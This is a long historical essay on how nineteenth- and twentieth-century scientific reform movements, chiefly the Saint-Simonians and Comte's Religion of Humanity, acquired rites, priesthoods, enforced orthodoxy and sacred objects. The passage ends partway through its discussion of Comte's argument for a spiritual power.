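# How Scientific and Technocratic Reform Movements Became Quasi-Religious Institutions

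## What it means for a reform movement to become quasi-religious

Since the early nineteenth century, several movements have tried to reorganize society through science or engineering. Their founders expected knowledge to replace faith as the way to settle disputes and decide how to live. Some of these movements nevertheless acquired features of a church, including a calendar of saints, a uniform and the embalmed body of a leader. Four left records detailed enough for historians to trace the change closely.

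The Saint-Simonians were French followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a nobleman who wanted scientists and industrialists to direct society. After he died in 1825, they started an economic journal. By the early 1830s they had a church led by Prosper Enfantin, its "Father", and in 1832 a group of them withdrew to his house on the edge of Paris and adopted a common costume.

Auguste Comte (1798–1857), once Saint-Simon's secretary, founded positivism, the doctrine that real knowledge consists of observable facts and the laws connecting them. From the late 1840s he built a Religion of Humanity on this doctrine, with a priesthood, sacraments and a calendar that honours great thinkers, artists and rulers in place of Catholic saints.

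Technocracy Inc. grew out of a survey of North American energy and industry that Howard Scott, a self-described engineer, led in New York in 1932. He incorporated the organization the following year. Its members wanted engineers to run the continent's economy and units of energy to replace money. By about 1940, they were wearing matching grey suits.

In the Soviet Union (1922–1991), the ruling Communist Party taught Marxism as scientific socialism, meaning knowledge of the laws by which societies develop. When Vladimir Lenin, the party's founder, died in January 1924, his successors had his body embalmed and displayed in Red Square.

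### Two ways to define religion

Whether these movements amount to religions depends on the definition of religion, on which scholars have never agreed. A substantive definition requires a particular content. The anthropologist Edward Tylor's classic definition of 1871 was "belief in spiritual beings", and later scholars widened it to include impersonal powers such as karma or the Dao, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Concept of Religion*. The Saint-Simonians can meet such a definition because they professed belief in God, and Enfantin's church taught that God is everything that exists. The other three movements do not meet most versions of it. Comte's Humanity consists of people (most of them dead), the Technocrats' units of energy belong to physics, and Marxists regard the laws of history as findings about this world. The laws of history do come close to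 meeting William James's 1902 description of an "unseen order" to which people should adjust themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry remarks that he never made clear why a political or economic order would not qualify.

A functional definition instead identifies religion by what beliefs and practices do, such as holding a group together or giving a life direction. The usual starting point is *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* by the French sociologist Durkheim (1912). He defines religion as a unified system of beliefs and practices about sacred things, meaning things "set apart and forbidden". These beliefs and practices "unite into one single moral community called a Church" everyone who holds to them. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's entry *Definition Of Religion* classes the uniting as the functional element and also finds a substantive one. The substantive element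 is a weak requirement because the sacred things need not be supernatural.

Durkheim used the word "Church" for a group whose members have a lasting tie to one another, whether it has a body of priests or almost no official direction. He contrasted this with magic, where a magician has a clientele whose members may never meet and who deal with him much as a sick man deals with his doctor.

The standard objection to functional definitions is that they include far too much. Football supporters could count as religious because they gather on fixed days, sing together, wear club colours and treat the ground as hallowed. So could citizens who salute a flag. Scholars using functional definitions have classed capitalism, nationalism, white supremacy, anti-racism and celebrity fandom as religions. If anything that binds people together counts, calling a movement religious means only that it binds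 people together. A scholar who then concludes that every society has religion has discovered nothing, because the definition already implies it.

Defenders reply that likeness to religion comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates this with five characteristics: belief in beings or powers beyond the empirical world, ethical norms, worship rituals, benefits that participants expect, and a sense of being a distinct community. A way of life with all five is a typical religion, one with four is still a clear case, and one with three is borderline. One with two falls short of being a religion, but such "quasi-religions" may be the most interesting things to compare with religions. Having only one characteristic is unremarkable. Critics answer that a long list with a low threshold will admit nearly anything. They are right, so the list has to be short and the threshold fixed.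 Nobody can prove such a working definition true or false, but it is good if it helps with the comparison at hand.

### A test with four signs

From here on, "quasi-religious institution" means an organization without a god or an afterlife that has rites, a recognized spiritual authority and a binding doctrine about ultimate matters, such as where history is heading or what a life is for. The Saint-Simonians had a God, so they do not fully meet the first condition, but the comparison includes them because they began as a school of economic and social reform and turned themselves into a church within a few years. The doctrine needs two separate checks, because rules can bind people without concerning ultimate matters, as a tax code does. Punishment for dissent shows that a doctrine is binding, and an object that members treat as sacred shows that, for them, something ultimate is at stake.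 The definition therefore has four features, and a historian can look for a sign of each.

| Feature | Sign in the record | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rites | Set words or actions, repeated on fixed dates or at births, marriages and deaths, that mark membership or honour something | Regular business meetings, an annual dinner |
| Priesthood or equivalent | An office whose holders rule on what members should believe or how they should live | Technical expertise, control of a budget |
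| Enforced orthodoxy | Leaders punish, demote or expel a member for an opinion on doctrine | Wide agreement, expulsion for fraud |
| Sacred object | A person, text, body or idea that members shield from mockery, bargaining and ordinary use | Respect for a founder, a logo |

The third sign, a recorded expulsion, is deliberately crude, but it is easy to perceive. Durkheim had relied on obligatory belief alone in an earlier definition, and he gave it up partly because obligation has "infinite gradations" and is sometimes hard to perceive. The sign misses groups whose doubters keep quiet or drift away, so its absence proves little where the records are thin. Some scholars distrust such lists altogether. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) reports the view of J. Gordon Melton, a historian of new religions, that no single checklist captures their diversity. That seems a serious problem for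 a survey of all new religions, but it matters less when putting the same questions to a handful of organizations.

A national society of civil engineers is clearly not quasi-religious. It may well have a rite. Many Canadian engineers, for example, take an obligation and receive an iron ring in a ceremony that Rudyard Kipling wrote in the 1920s. But its officers and committees only set standards and admit members, and have no say in how members raise their children or what they think history is for. The society expels people, typically for taking bribes or signing off drawings they never checked. A member who believes that the society's own load tables are wrong writes a paper, and if tests support her, the committee changes the tables. Members then discard the old edition, which they would not do with a sacred text. The society therefore has only one of the four features, and only in some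 countries. Building owners are like the magician's customers, because they hire an engineer for a service without joining a community.

### Charisma and what becomes of it

The signs describe a state that an organization can be in. To explain how organizations reach it, most scholars begin with the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority as legitimate: legal rules, tradition, and charisma. Charisma is a quality for which followers treat a person as having "supernatural, superhuman, or at least specifically exceptional powers or qualities". Because of the words "at least", the definition covers a founder who claims only exceptional insight. It also doesn't depend on whether the powers are real. Weber classed shamans and war heroes with Kurt Eisner, a socialist intellectual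 who led a revolution in Bavaria, and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who Weber thought might have been a swindler.

A purely charismatic group has no salaries, careers or fixed jurisdictions. The leader calls disciples, who live on gifts or booty, and makes rulings case by case. In Weber's account, followers also have a duty to recognize the leader, so anyone who refuses is at fault, not merely unconvinced. This duty is an early form of orthodoxy. But the leader's authority will probably vanish if the leader fails for long to benefit the followers.

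Weber wrote that pure charisma exists only "in the process of originating", and that a group that survives must convert it into offices, rules and ceremonies, a process he called routinization. Followers want the community to continue, and the leader's staff want this even more because they would like a family life and a secure position. The question of succession becomes urgent when the leader dies. The group may search for a successor by known signs, as Tibetans do for a Dalai Lama, or consult an oracle. The leader may have named an heir, the staff may pick one, or charisma may pass down a family. It may also pass by ritual, through anointing or the laying on of hands. It then belongs to the office, so a priest's acts are valid whatever his character. The group also needs a regular income, because gifts will not pay for permanent administration, and once it has one, a paid clergy separates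 from the laity. Weber said explicitly that the same happens in political parties.

Weber's account of routinization explains much about the priesthoods and ceremonies of quasi-religious movements, but less about their other features. He expected every charismatic group that lasts to become routinized, and the result can be an ordinary bureaucracy. A founder's death therefore cannot by itself explain why one movement became a church and another a bureaucracy. Explaining the difference requires identifying other causes and comparing movements to test them. Routinization also does not always follow the founder's death, since Comte designed his priesthood himself while he was alive to lead it.

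### Political religion

A separate literature deals with parties and states. "Political religion" generally means a movement or state that treats a worldly object, such as a class, a party or a leader, as sacred. *Totalitarianisms as Political Religions in the 20th Century* (Seitschek, 2021) traces the phrase to the early seventeenth century, when the Dominican philosopher Tommaso Campanella used it in discussing public ceremony and preaching. Its modern use began with the political theorist Eric Voegelin, who published *The Political Religions* in 1938. He argued that the mass movements of his time had to be understood above all as religious, and that the secularization of life had created the conditions for them. In 1944 the French sociologist Raymond Aron applied the related term "secular religion" to doctrines that promise mankind salvation in this world. The most usable definition comes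 from the Italian historian Emilio Gentile. His *A Never-Never Religion, A Substitute for Religion, or a New Religion?* defines a secular religion as a more or less developed system of beliefs, myths, rituals and symbols that gives a worldly thing an aura of sacredness and makes it an object of devotion. Gentile adds that people can do this with science or sport as well as with politics.

Opponents think the theory mistakes political theater for faith. Gaetano Mosca, an Italian founder of political science, argued in 1895 that parties and sects alike use pomp to manipulate crowds. Gentile accepts this for some cases but doubts it for mass movements, where followers often create the rites themselves. Historians of the French Revolution disagreed on the same point. Alphonse Aulard saw the cult of Reason as a wartime stopgap to stir up patriotism, while Albert Mathiez saw it as a true, though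 short-lived, religion that arose spontaneously. In *Religion and Politics* (1953), Hannah Arendt argued instead that communism is an ideology, a system that deduces the whole course of history from one premise, and denied that it answers the questions religion answers. Erik van Ree's objection concerns Stalinism in particular, where he finds much that is sacred but nothing divine, as VoegelinView's *Notes on Stalinism as a Secular Religion* reports. The four signs do not settle these disputes. A procession is a rite whether or not its organizer believes in it, and finding out what the organizer believed requires letters, diaries or minutes.

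### What the evidence can establish

The main evidence for the historical movements is documents of that kind, along with statutes, catechisms and journals. These show what leaders prescribed and whom they expelled. Attendance is harder to establish. For example, Comte's list of nine sacraments doesn't show how many people ever received one. Testing a proposed cause requires comparing movements that began with similar ideas and ended differently, although any two will differ in more than one respect.

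Statistics on many groups, such as nineteenth-century American communes, show which traits are associated with long survival, but not whether a strict dress code kept members loyal or loyal members were more willing to accept one. Experimenters can test for cause by assigning people to a ritual at random, though they usually observe strangers for a short time, while the question is about believers over decades. Fieldworkers observe believers and can be present when a prediction fails, but they study one group at a time and risk changing it by being there. Surveys give proportions, which depend on what people are willing to say about themselves and on who replies.

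None of this corrects a flaw in the selection of the four movements, which were chosen because they became religious. They therefore cannot show how often reform movements with scientific ambitions do so. They can show that it happened, in what order, and who made the decisions. Identifying causes is harder. To tell whether a commanding leader helps turn a movement into a church, one would also have to count the commanding leaders whose societies never became religious, which is difficult because few historians study those societies.

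## The Saint-Simonians: from an economic journal to a church, 1825–1835

### Saint-Simon's programme

Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825) spent about thirty years looking for a scientific way to reorganize society after the French Revolution. He made a fortune speculating in land that the revolutionary government had confiscated. Then he took lodgings opposite the École polytechnique, the state school in Paris that trained military and civil engineers, and followed its courses for three years. Charléty's *Histoire du saint-simonisme* (1931) describes the plan he published in 1802 for a Council of Newton. The public would elect scientists and artists to the council and pay them by international subscription. They would meet at Newton's tomb and direct humanity by the law of gravity, which Saint-Simon thought governed societies as well as planets. He regarded physicists as the high priests of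 the only possible religion and reported that God had told him this in a dream.

Saint-Simon's earlier plans had put scientists in the lead, but their complacency under Napoleon convinced him that they needed moral guidance themselves. By the end of his career, as Brick explains in *The Proffered Pen* (2011), he had divided useful people by three functions, an idea he took from the physiologist Xavier Bichat. Workers and the industrialists who directed them gave society its motion, scientists did its reasoning, and artists and religious leaders supplied its emotions. Artists would now decide what society should aim at and persuade everyone else to want it, scientists would find the means, and industrialists would carry out the work. He counted landed aristocrats, government officials, soldiers and lawyers as idlers because they performed none of these functions.

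Saint-Simon explained the lack of such guidance with a theory of history. He argued in *The New Christianity* (1825) that Europeans worked out general principles and built institutions on them from the rise of Christianity to the fifteenth century. In his account, they then turned to particular facts and private interests, which gave them the natural sciences but also made them selfish. His disciples developed this into a theory of organic and critical periods. In an organic period, people share a doctrine and their institutions fit their morals. Morals then outgrow the institutions, and a critical period of doubt and conflict follows. The disciples found two such cycles in the past and expected to open a third and final organic period. Free debate had a low standing in this theory because disagreement was a symptom of a critical period and would disappear when the period ended.

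*The New Christianity*, Saint-Simon's last book, begins its case for religion with the division of labour. As the arts, science and industry progress, people's work becomes more specialized, so they focus on their own jobs and lose sight of the interests they share with everyone else. Saint-Simon thought the purpose of religious ritual was to draw their attention back to those interests when they gathered regularly on their days of rest. An industrial society therefore needs better ritual than a simple society does. He wanted preachers to make audiences tremble or hope, poets to write verses for the congregation to recite in chorus, and architects to design temples that would heighten the effect. Durkheim would also credit ritual with holding groups together, but he was explaining existing rituals rather than prescribing a new one. Saint-Simon's evidence was slight, consisting mainly of the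 selfishness of his own time.

The new religion had one moral principle, that all men should behave as brothers. Saint-Simon restated it as a duty to improve the condition of the poorest class as quickly as possible. Ritual and dogma were only accessories, and New Christians could convert others only by persuasion. But he also wrote that a church may be considered infallible "without reservations" when the men most capable of guiding society lead it, and he did not say who would identify those men.

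### The journal and the turn to religion

Few friends followed Saint-Simon's coffin in May 1825. After the burial, Olinde Rodrigues, a mathematician and his most devoted disciple, took the other pupils home, and they decided to start a journal, as Weill relates in *L'École saint-simonienne* (1896). *Le Producteur* first appeared that autumn. Auguste Comte wrote philosophical articles for it that Weill describes as pure positivism, without any religious idea. Prosper Enfantin (1796–1864), a former student of the École polytechnique, wrote on economics. He argued that bankers could use credit to move money from idle owners to people who worked, and that inheritance corrupted sons by making them wish for their fathers' deaths.

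The contributors thought they were doing science, but they already wanted an authority over belief. They proposed giving scientists a "spiritual power", separate from government, to control education and general ideas. They expected what they called the supposed dogma of freedom of conscience to disappear once this power taught a doctrine based on scientific proof. The liberal politician Benjamin Constant likened them to the priests of ancient Egypt. He objected that everyone believes his own opinion to be true, so the doctrine would let anyone silence opponents by accusing them of error. At the time, the group had no rites, clergy or creed about God. The demand for orthodoxy was therefore the first of the four features of a quasi-religious institution to appear.

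*Le Producteur* closed at the end of 1826. Its prose was heavy, and most readers cared about the quarrel between liberals and defenders of the old monarchy, which the editors considered beneath them. The banker Jacques Laffitte told Enfantin that he hung his posters too high for anyone to read.

The disciples kept meeting at their base, a mortgage bank where Rodrigues had become director and found Enfantin a post as cashier. After long debates there, they turned their philosophy into a religion. Weill attributes much of this to the period, when Romantic writers were describing the misery of life without faith and many young Parisians hated the Jesuits but were curious about every new sect. The group learned history from Joseph de Maistre, a Catholic reactionary who had predicted either a new religion or an extraordinary renewal of Christianity. They kept his admiration for the medieval Church's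 organization but dropped its theology. They took another idea from Madame de Staël's book on Germany, the German writer Lessing's view that religions educate humanity in stages.

Weill considers Olinde's younger brother, Eugène Rodrigues, the main inspiration for the change. Eugène had read the Bible and the Koran closely. He wrote letters placing religion above philosophy and science, vowed chastity and died at twenty-three. Some members resisted because they reread Saint-Simon and found only a philosopher. Olinde seems to have settled this dispute about ideas by quoting the founder. He answered that Saint-Simon had kept developing his thought until his death and had said, on handing over *The New Christianity*, that the whole doctrine was in it.

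Saint-Amand Bazard, a former member of the Carbonari, a secret revolutionary society, presented the system in public lectures from 1828. He, Enfantin and colleagues published the first year's lectures as *The Doctrine of Saint-Simon*. The disciples now proposed to abolish inheritance and make a central bank the heir to all productive property. They also held that a true political system must regulate the entire social order, as the law of Moses and medieval Catholicism had done.

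### The church and its numbers

At the end of 1829 the members recognized Bazard and Enfantin as joint "Supreme Fathers". A college of senior disciples ranked below them, followed by lower degrees through which a recruit could rise. The Fathers ranked members by how capable they judged them to be, so the hierarchy was a small model of the society they wanted. Members confessed to their superiors, and in the disputes of 1831 some confessed in front of the whole college.

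By 1831 the movement had nine meeting places in Paris. Facchini and Grazi (2025), in *Religious Transformations in Europe*, describe gatherings where members in costume first performed their rites in front of the public, then taught the doctrine and discussed it with the audience. The Saint-Simonians called their followers apostles and their leaders priests, and they described joining as a conversion. From 1830 they had a newspaper, *Le Globe*, and they sent missions across France and abroad. Lyon became the movement's second capital, and in Belgium, then in revolution, the missionaries drew crowds in the thousands.

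Enfantin put the number of followers at 40,000, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Barthélemy Prosper Enfantin*, though nothing suggests that anyone kept a list of that many names. Brick writes more cautiously that the Saint-Simonians "could claim" tens of thousands between 1829 and 1832. The historian Antoine Picon, in *Industrie et régénération sociale*, counts several hundred adherents on the eve of the July 1830 revolution, and Facchini and Grazi put the first inner circle at fourteen. The movement grew quickly after July 1830, which explains some of the gap. The rest probably depends on who counts as a follower. Enfantin's total might include someone who heard one sermon in Brussels but had not accepted a place in the hierarchy.

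The movement already had rites and a priesthood, and it had a sacred person in Saint-Simon, whom hardly anyone had known during his life. Charléty observes that his disciples came to regard him as a Messiah and his thought as divine revelation, although they claimed no miracles for him. In Weber's account of charisma, followers usually gather around a living leader and have to replace him when he dies. Saint-Simon's followers instead gave him most of his authority after his death. Facchini and Grazi report a sociological explanation by Robert Alun Jones and Robert Anservitz, who point to Saint-Simon's personal charm for the young men of the first circle. That may be right about the fourteen, but it cannot explain the silk workers of Lyon, who never met him.

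### The schism, Ménilmontant and Egypt

In the summer of 1831 Enfantin began to teach a new sexual morality. He argued that some people are constant in love and others changeable, and that Christian marriage suits only the constant. A just society would make room for both, and a priestly couple would guide them. Many members, and most of the public, took this as a call to hold women in common. Bazard would accept divorce but not Enfantin's doctrine. After months of argument and failed compromises, he withdrew in November 1831, and many leading members left too.

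The system had no way to settle such a quarrel. The most capable were supposed to lead and everyone else to recognize them, but the two Supreme Fathers disagreed about marriage. Members could not vote, since the doctrine rejected electing superiors, and no experiment could show which man was right. The minority therefore had to submit or leave. Because Bazard chose to leave, the schism is weaker evidence of enforced orthodoxy than an expulsion would be, but in practice dissenters could no longer hold office in the church. Olinde Rodrigues, who had stayed with Enfantin, broke with him early in 1832.

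Enfantin now declared that man alone could not complete the new moral law. He said a female Messiah had to join him as Mother, and he kept an empty chair next to his own until she came. He also excluded women from the hierarchy until her arrival, even though the movement preached their emancipation.

In April 1832, with money short and *Le Globe* closing, Prosper Enfantin withdrew to his family's house at Ménilmontant, on the edge of Paris, with about forty of the roughly 40,000 followers he claimed. The men lived in celibacy and without servants, so engineers and lawyers dug the garden and washed the dishes. In June they adopted a costume with a waistcoat that buttoned at the back. Each man needed a comrade to fasten it, which was meant to teach dependence on others. They also wrote a scripture, *Le Livre nouveau*, which pictures history as an inverted cone cut by planes at right angles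 to its axis, with each section representing a layer in the formation of humanity. Abel Transon, a graduate of the École polytechnique, later remarked that this geometry must have tickled the engineers among them.

The government was already watching the Saint-Simonians. Many people blamed their preaching, with uncertain justification, for the revolt of the Lyon silk workers in November 1831. Prosecutors charged Enfantin and several associates with outraging public morality in print and with breaking the law on associations. The trial took place on 27 and 28 August 1832. In *The École Saint-Simonienne's Outrage to Public Morals*, Smart (2005) argues that the real offence was political, because the accused insisted that the basic social unit was man and woman together and so questioned the idea of a social contract on which the regime rested. The court sentenced Enfantin, Michel Chevalier,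 who had edited *Le Globe*, and Charles Duveyrier to a year in prison.

While Enfantin was in prison, a party called the Companions of the Woman sailed east to look for the female Messiah, but did not find her. He was free by August 1833 and led an expedition to Egypt, where he hoped to persuade the viceroy, Mehmet Ali, to build a canal from the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. The viceroy instead put the volunteers to work on a dam across the Nile, where several died. The Saint-Simonians are a poor test case for later psychological research on how groups behave when a prediction fails, because they faced prison, poverty and disease at the same time. Félix Tourneux, an engineer, wrote on the boat home that he had had enough of a morality he called "mystical and speculative". By 1835 nearly all the polytechnicians had left.

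Charles Lambert, a mining engineer, stayed with the group. In 1833 he wrote to Enfantin that astronomy should now obey a law of progress, under which the world would change to satisfy the will of providence "revealed by the priest". He expected the earth's axis to straighten gradually until the whole planet enjoyed perpetual spring. Lambert thought that Pierre-Simon Laplace, the leading astronomer of the age, who had argued that the solar system was stable, had dismissed the idea of a changing universe too quickly. The group had wanted scientists to replace priests in 1826, but by 1833 Lambert was ready to let a priest correct the astronomers.

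### Was it a religion of engineers?

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1952) argued that modern socialism and "scientism", his word for the misuse of scientific methods in studying society, both came directly from the scientists and engineers of Paris, above all from the École polytechnique. In *The Counter-Revolution of Science*, he titled the chapter on Enfantin's group "The Religion of the Engineers". In his view, engineers learn to control processes rationally, and when they meet a society without such order, the more active of them develop "a passion for imposing on society the order" they cannot find (quoted in Econlib 2007).

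Picon searched the Saint-Simonian correspondence in the Arsenal library in Paris for graduates and former students of the École polytechnique. He found about sixty who were committed, meaning that they had worked to spread the doctrine or put it into practice. Another seventy or so were sympathizers, most of whom had written to *Le Globe* in the early 1830s. The school had some 3,500 living graduates at the time, so fewer than 2 per cent were committed and fewer than 4 per cent were either committed or sympathetic. Picon adds that the true audience was probably larger, because many readers never wrote in.

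These low proportions do not by themselves refute Hayek. Only about one in nine thousand of France's more than thirty million people was a polytechnician, so sixty in a movement of several hundred, or even of 40,000, is far more than chance would produce. But the leaders recruited them deliberately. Enfantin called the school "the channel" through which the movement's ideas should spread, and members lectured to its students and sent engineers free copies of *Le Globe*. This recruiting could explain the number of polytechnicians in the movement, whatever the school taught.

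A comparison within the school is stronger evidence against the thesis. A little over ten of the roughly seventy engineers in the state mining corps were committed Saint-Simonians, about one in seven. The corps of roads and bridges had nearly twice as many, but it employed 546 engineers, so the share was fewer than one in 25. Men in both corps had gone through the École polytechnique, so their training there cannot account for the difference. Picon thinks the difference came from their work. Mining engineers mostly advised private owners on behalf of the state, and the doctrine offered them a grander version of the same role, as organizers of all industry. However, the numbers are small, and a few friends persuading one another could have produced much of the gap.

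Most of the polytechnicians wanted the movement's economics, not its church. They liked the praise of industry and banking, and above all the railways. Charles Didion, an engineer, complained to Chevalier that the movement had two newspapers of the future and none of the present. Another correspondent, Bardin, wrote that the word "religion" affected him worse than water affects a man with rabies. There were exceptions, such as a young artillery officer who addressed Enfantin as "my father" and declared his faith that they would convert the world. Picon warns that historians may have underrated this side of the letters. Still, Eugène Rodrigues, who did most to give the movement its religion, was not an engineer, and the teachers who mattered to him were theologians and philosophers. Hayek's thesis partly explains the movement's taste for planning, but it doesn't explain the church.

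### Why a church

Saint-Simon's disciples debated and adopted their religion from about 1827 to 1829, in a small educated circle around a bank, and only afterwards tried to build a mass movement. Saint-Simon himself had addressed the rich first, so that his ideas would not set the poor against them. David Levi, an Italian follower, wrote in 1897 that religion was needed to reach ordinary people, because pure science did not attract the masses and they wanted "imagination, passion and art". The dates do not support this as an account of the religion's origin, but it fits the sermons and missions of 1830 and 1831 much better.

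Strube (2017), in *Revolution, Illuminismus und Theosophie*, holds that religion was the basis of early French socialism, and that later Marxists hid this to set their own "scientific" socialism apart. He finds that practically every French-language study of the socialists between the mid-1830s and the early 1850s placed them in a religious tradition, usually a heretical one. Many of the writers he cites were opponents, for whom "heretic" was a convenient insult, but he also cites socialists who proudly claimed descent from medieval heretics. The case is strong for Saint-Simon himself. Iogna-Prat, in *Saint-Simon en quête d'un « christianisme définitif »* (2025), finds religion already built into a political work of 1821, where Saint-Simon transfers the clergy's power over opinion and education to a more enlightened class. His school, however, published for a year without religion, and some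 members objected when it was introduced. Although their founder was religious, they still had to choose which of his ideas to follow.

Other explanations concern the members' lives. Under the restored monarchy, which ruled from 1815 to 1830, landed families held most of the power, promotion was slow, and young engineers spent years on routine work in remote provinces. The mining corps sent Jean Reynaud to Corsica, which had no minerals worth mining, and he called his duties there completely illusory. Enfantin had to leave the École polytechnique because his family ran out of money. Picon grants that such frustrations were real but says they give context for the conversions more than they explain them. Many frustrated engineers never joined. Those who did wanted a movement that promised them importance, but *Le Producteur* had already offered that without a priesthood, so frustration alone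 does not explain why the movement became a church.

A taste for hierarchy helps explain how Enfantin kept any following after 1831. Guillaume Comoy, an engineer of roads and bridges, told *Le Globe* that he had long believed no society could be stable without ranks. Lambert said he had never been able to work at anything without a place in a hierarchy, and gave this as his reason for staying loyal to Enfantin despite disliking his moral teaching. Such men would keep obeying Enfantin even when they no longer agreed with him. Their taste for hierarchy does not explain the rites, however, since they could have found ranks in the army.

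The rivalry between the Fathers probably made the church stranger, though it came too late to have created it. Bazard cared most about politics and organization, while Enfantin cared most about morals and preaching. When Bazard left, he took with him many of the people with enough standing to contradict Enfantin. Those who remained were on average more devoted, so Enfantin could ask more of them, and his demands drove out more of the doubters. A movement can become extreme in this way because its moderates leave, even if no member changes his mind.

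The demand for authority seems to have mattered most. By 1826 the disciples had a theory of history in which disagreement was a disease, and a plan for a body that would cure it by teaching everyone the truth. They had no proofs that could compel agreement on how to live, but de Maistre showed them an institution that had won agreement without such proofs. This interpretation rests on the order of events and on what the members read, and would be more secure if minutes of the debates at the bank recorded who said what.

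### After the church

The state took the engineers back with little difficulty. In 1834 Alexis Legrand, head of the corps of roads and bridges, wrote that several had returned to "saner ideas" and that the administration had no reason to regret employing them. Chevalier rejoined the mining corps, became a professor at the Collège de France and later helped shape Napoleon III's economic policy. Gabriel Lamé and Émile Clapeyron, whom the movement's plans for public works had attracted, entered the Academy of Sciences. Didion ran the Orléans railway company.

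By 1848, according to Ohio University's *Saint-Simonians*, Enfantin was an administrator of the Paris–Lyon railway and the brothers Émile and Isaac Pereire were involved in the northern line. The Pereires later founded the Crédit Mobilier, a bank that financed railways and industry under Napoleon III. Others kept different parts of the doctrine. Hippolyte Carnot served briefly as minister of education after the revolution of 1848, and women with a Saint-Simonian past, among them Eugénie Niboyet and Suzanne Voilquin, led the feminist press. Without a Father to enforce their once-shared creed, the former Saint-Simonians split over Louis-Napoleon's coup of December 1851. The businessmen welcomed it, while Carnot and his friends had placed their hopes in the republic it destroyed.

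The Saint-Simonians' later success in building railways is evidence against Saint-Simon's argument that industry needed a religion. They had given up the rites by then, and they built the railways with share capital and engineers. The church may have given them confidence and friends to do business with, but England built many railways without such a church.

Most of what historians know about the church comes from its own archive. Members kept their letters, but the collection opened to researchers only in 1894, thirty years after Enfantin's death. Kucherenko (1975) notes that the standard histories, including those of Weill and Charléty, followed soon afterwards. Picon's counts draw on the same collection. People who wrote to a Saint-Simonian newspaper were literate and had some interest in the cause, so workers who heard a sermon and left unimpressed are mostly missing. Outside the archive,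 much of the surviving comment is hostile. Cartoonists drew the costumes, prosecutors collected the passages on sex, and Louis Reybaud, a liberal whose 1840 study long shaped the history of socialism, placed the Saint-Simonians alongside druids and magicians. As a result, the forty men at Ménilmontant are far better documented than the thousands who may have heard the preachers, and the Saint-Simonians' waistcoat is better known than their plan for a central bank.

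## Comte's Religion of Humanity

Auguste Comte took the idea of a spiritual power from Saint-Simon and worked on it for most of his life. He grew up in Montpellier in a Catholic, royalist family, and by fourteen he had declared himself an atheist and a republican. Two years later he entered the École polytechnique. In 1816, after a protest he had helped lead, the government closed the school and dismissed its students. He became Saint-Simon's secretary the next year and left him in 1824, after they quarrelled over credit for an essay Comte had written. According to Wernick, in *The Anthem Companion to Auguste Comte*, Comte barely mentioned Saint-Simon again, except to call him "a depraved juggler".

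Comte's 1822 plan for the scientific work needed to reorganize society contains his law of three stages. He held that human thinking on any subject begins in a theological stage, when people explain events by the wishes of gods or spirits. In the metaphysical stage, they replace the gods with abstractions such as Nature. In the positive stage, they stop looking for ultimate causes and look for laws that let them predict. People might first blame an epidemic on an angry god, then on a corrupt principle in the air, and finally record which wells the victims drank from. Comte thought simple subjects reach the positive stage first. Astronomy got there before physics, chemistry and biology, and the study of society, for which he coined the word "sociology", would come last because it is the most complicated. He set this out in the six volumes of the *Course of Positive Philosophy* (1830–1842).

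An obvious objection to Comte's three stages is that theology has not disappeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Auguste Comte* suggests reading the stages as kinds of thinking that coexist in changing proportions. This reading is more plausible, but it is of little use to a universal religion, because if some people will always think theologically, nobody can promise that everyone will one day accept a scientific doctrine.

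### The argument for a spiritual power

Comte's case for a spiritual power changed little between the essays of the 1820s and his last books. It has five steps:

1. A society holds together only if its members share beliefs about how to live.
2. Free criticism dissolves such beliefs and puts nothing in their place.
3. Theology can no longer supply them.
4. Science can, now that it extends to society.
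5. Therefore a body of trained teachers, independent of the government, must teach these beliefs and guard them.

Comte thought shared beliefs were necessary because interests and passions pull people apart. Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher, replied that feelings govern the world and ideas only guide them. John Stuart Mill, who had exchanged letters with Comte in the 1840s and published a book about him in 1865, defended him on this point by comparing feelings to the steam that moves a ship and ideas to the steersman who decides where it goes. This is a good argument that beliefs matter, but it doesn't show that everyone has to hold the same ones, and Mill complained that Comte had never asked why all human life should point to a single object. Frenchmen who disagreed about God still used the same courts and money. Some agreement is evidently necessary, but Comte did not say how much.

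Comte credited criticism with destroying the feudal order but wanted it to stop once a new doctrine was ready. His main evidence was the French Revolution. Mill thought he had overlooked Protestant countries such as Scotland, where believers had to find the true doctrine for themselves or risk damnation. Scottish peasants explained the Bible to their neighbours and debated every point of the creed, and Mill thought them better educated than the poor almost anywhere else. He raised this as a gap in Comte's history, but it also counts against the premise that continued criticism dissolves a society, because Scotland held together through all that argument. A follower of Comte could answer that the Scots still shared the text they were arguing about.

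Comte argued in the *Catechism of Positive Religion* (1852) that no supernatural faith could unite mankind, because Christianity and Islam had both tried to become universal and had blocked each other. Neither had united mankind, as he said, but he was wrong to expect both to wither, and there was evidence against this in France itself. *Religion of Humanity Revisited* (Ataman 2001) points out that the counter-revolution had shown how loyal many of the French still were to the Catholic Church, and that the civil war was especially bitter around Montpellier, Comte's birthplace.

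The weakest claim is that science can supply the missing beliefs. A government might use sociology to predict the effects of a law, but a moral doctrine also has to establish what people should want. Comte tried to derive this from the brain. Following Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, he assigned mental functions to separate organs of the brain. He listed eighteen functions, including the three social instincts of attachment, veneration and kindness. *The Early Development of the Religion of Humanity* (Pickering, 2010) quotes an 1852 letter in which Comte called the existence of altruistic instincts "the principal discovery of modern science" and the direct source of his religion. He concluded that duty and happiness coincide in living for others.

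Mill had strong doubts about phrenology, and it has no scientific standing today. Comte's use of it was also circular, because the biological foundation of his social doctrine came largely from the doctrine itself. The priest in the *Catechism* says that sociology alone guided him in drawing up the table of the brain, and that observations of animals served to check it. Even a correct map of the brain would show only that people have kind feelings, not that kindness should be their sole motive, as Comte wanted. Mill called him a "morality-intoxicated man" who had left no room between duty and sin for acts that are good but optional.

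Comte's best defence of the teachers was that everyone already trusts experts. In an early essay, he wrote that nobody claims liberty of conscience in astronomy or chemistry, because competent people have established the principles. Politics looked different, he thought, only because its principles were not yet settled. Mill accepted much of this. Most people have to take most of their opinions on authority, and Comte wanted to give everyone a long scientific education so that their trust would at least be informed.

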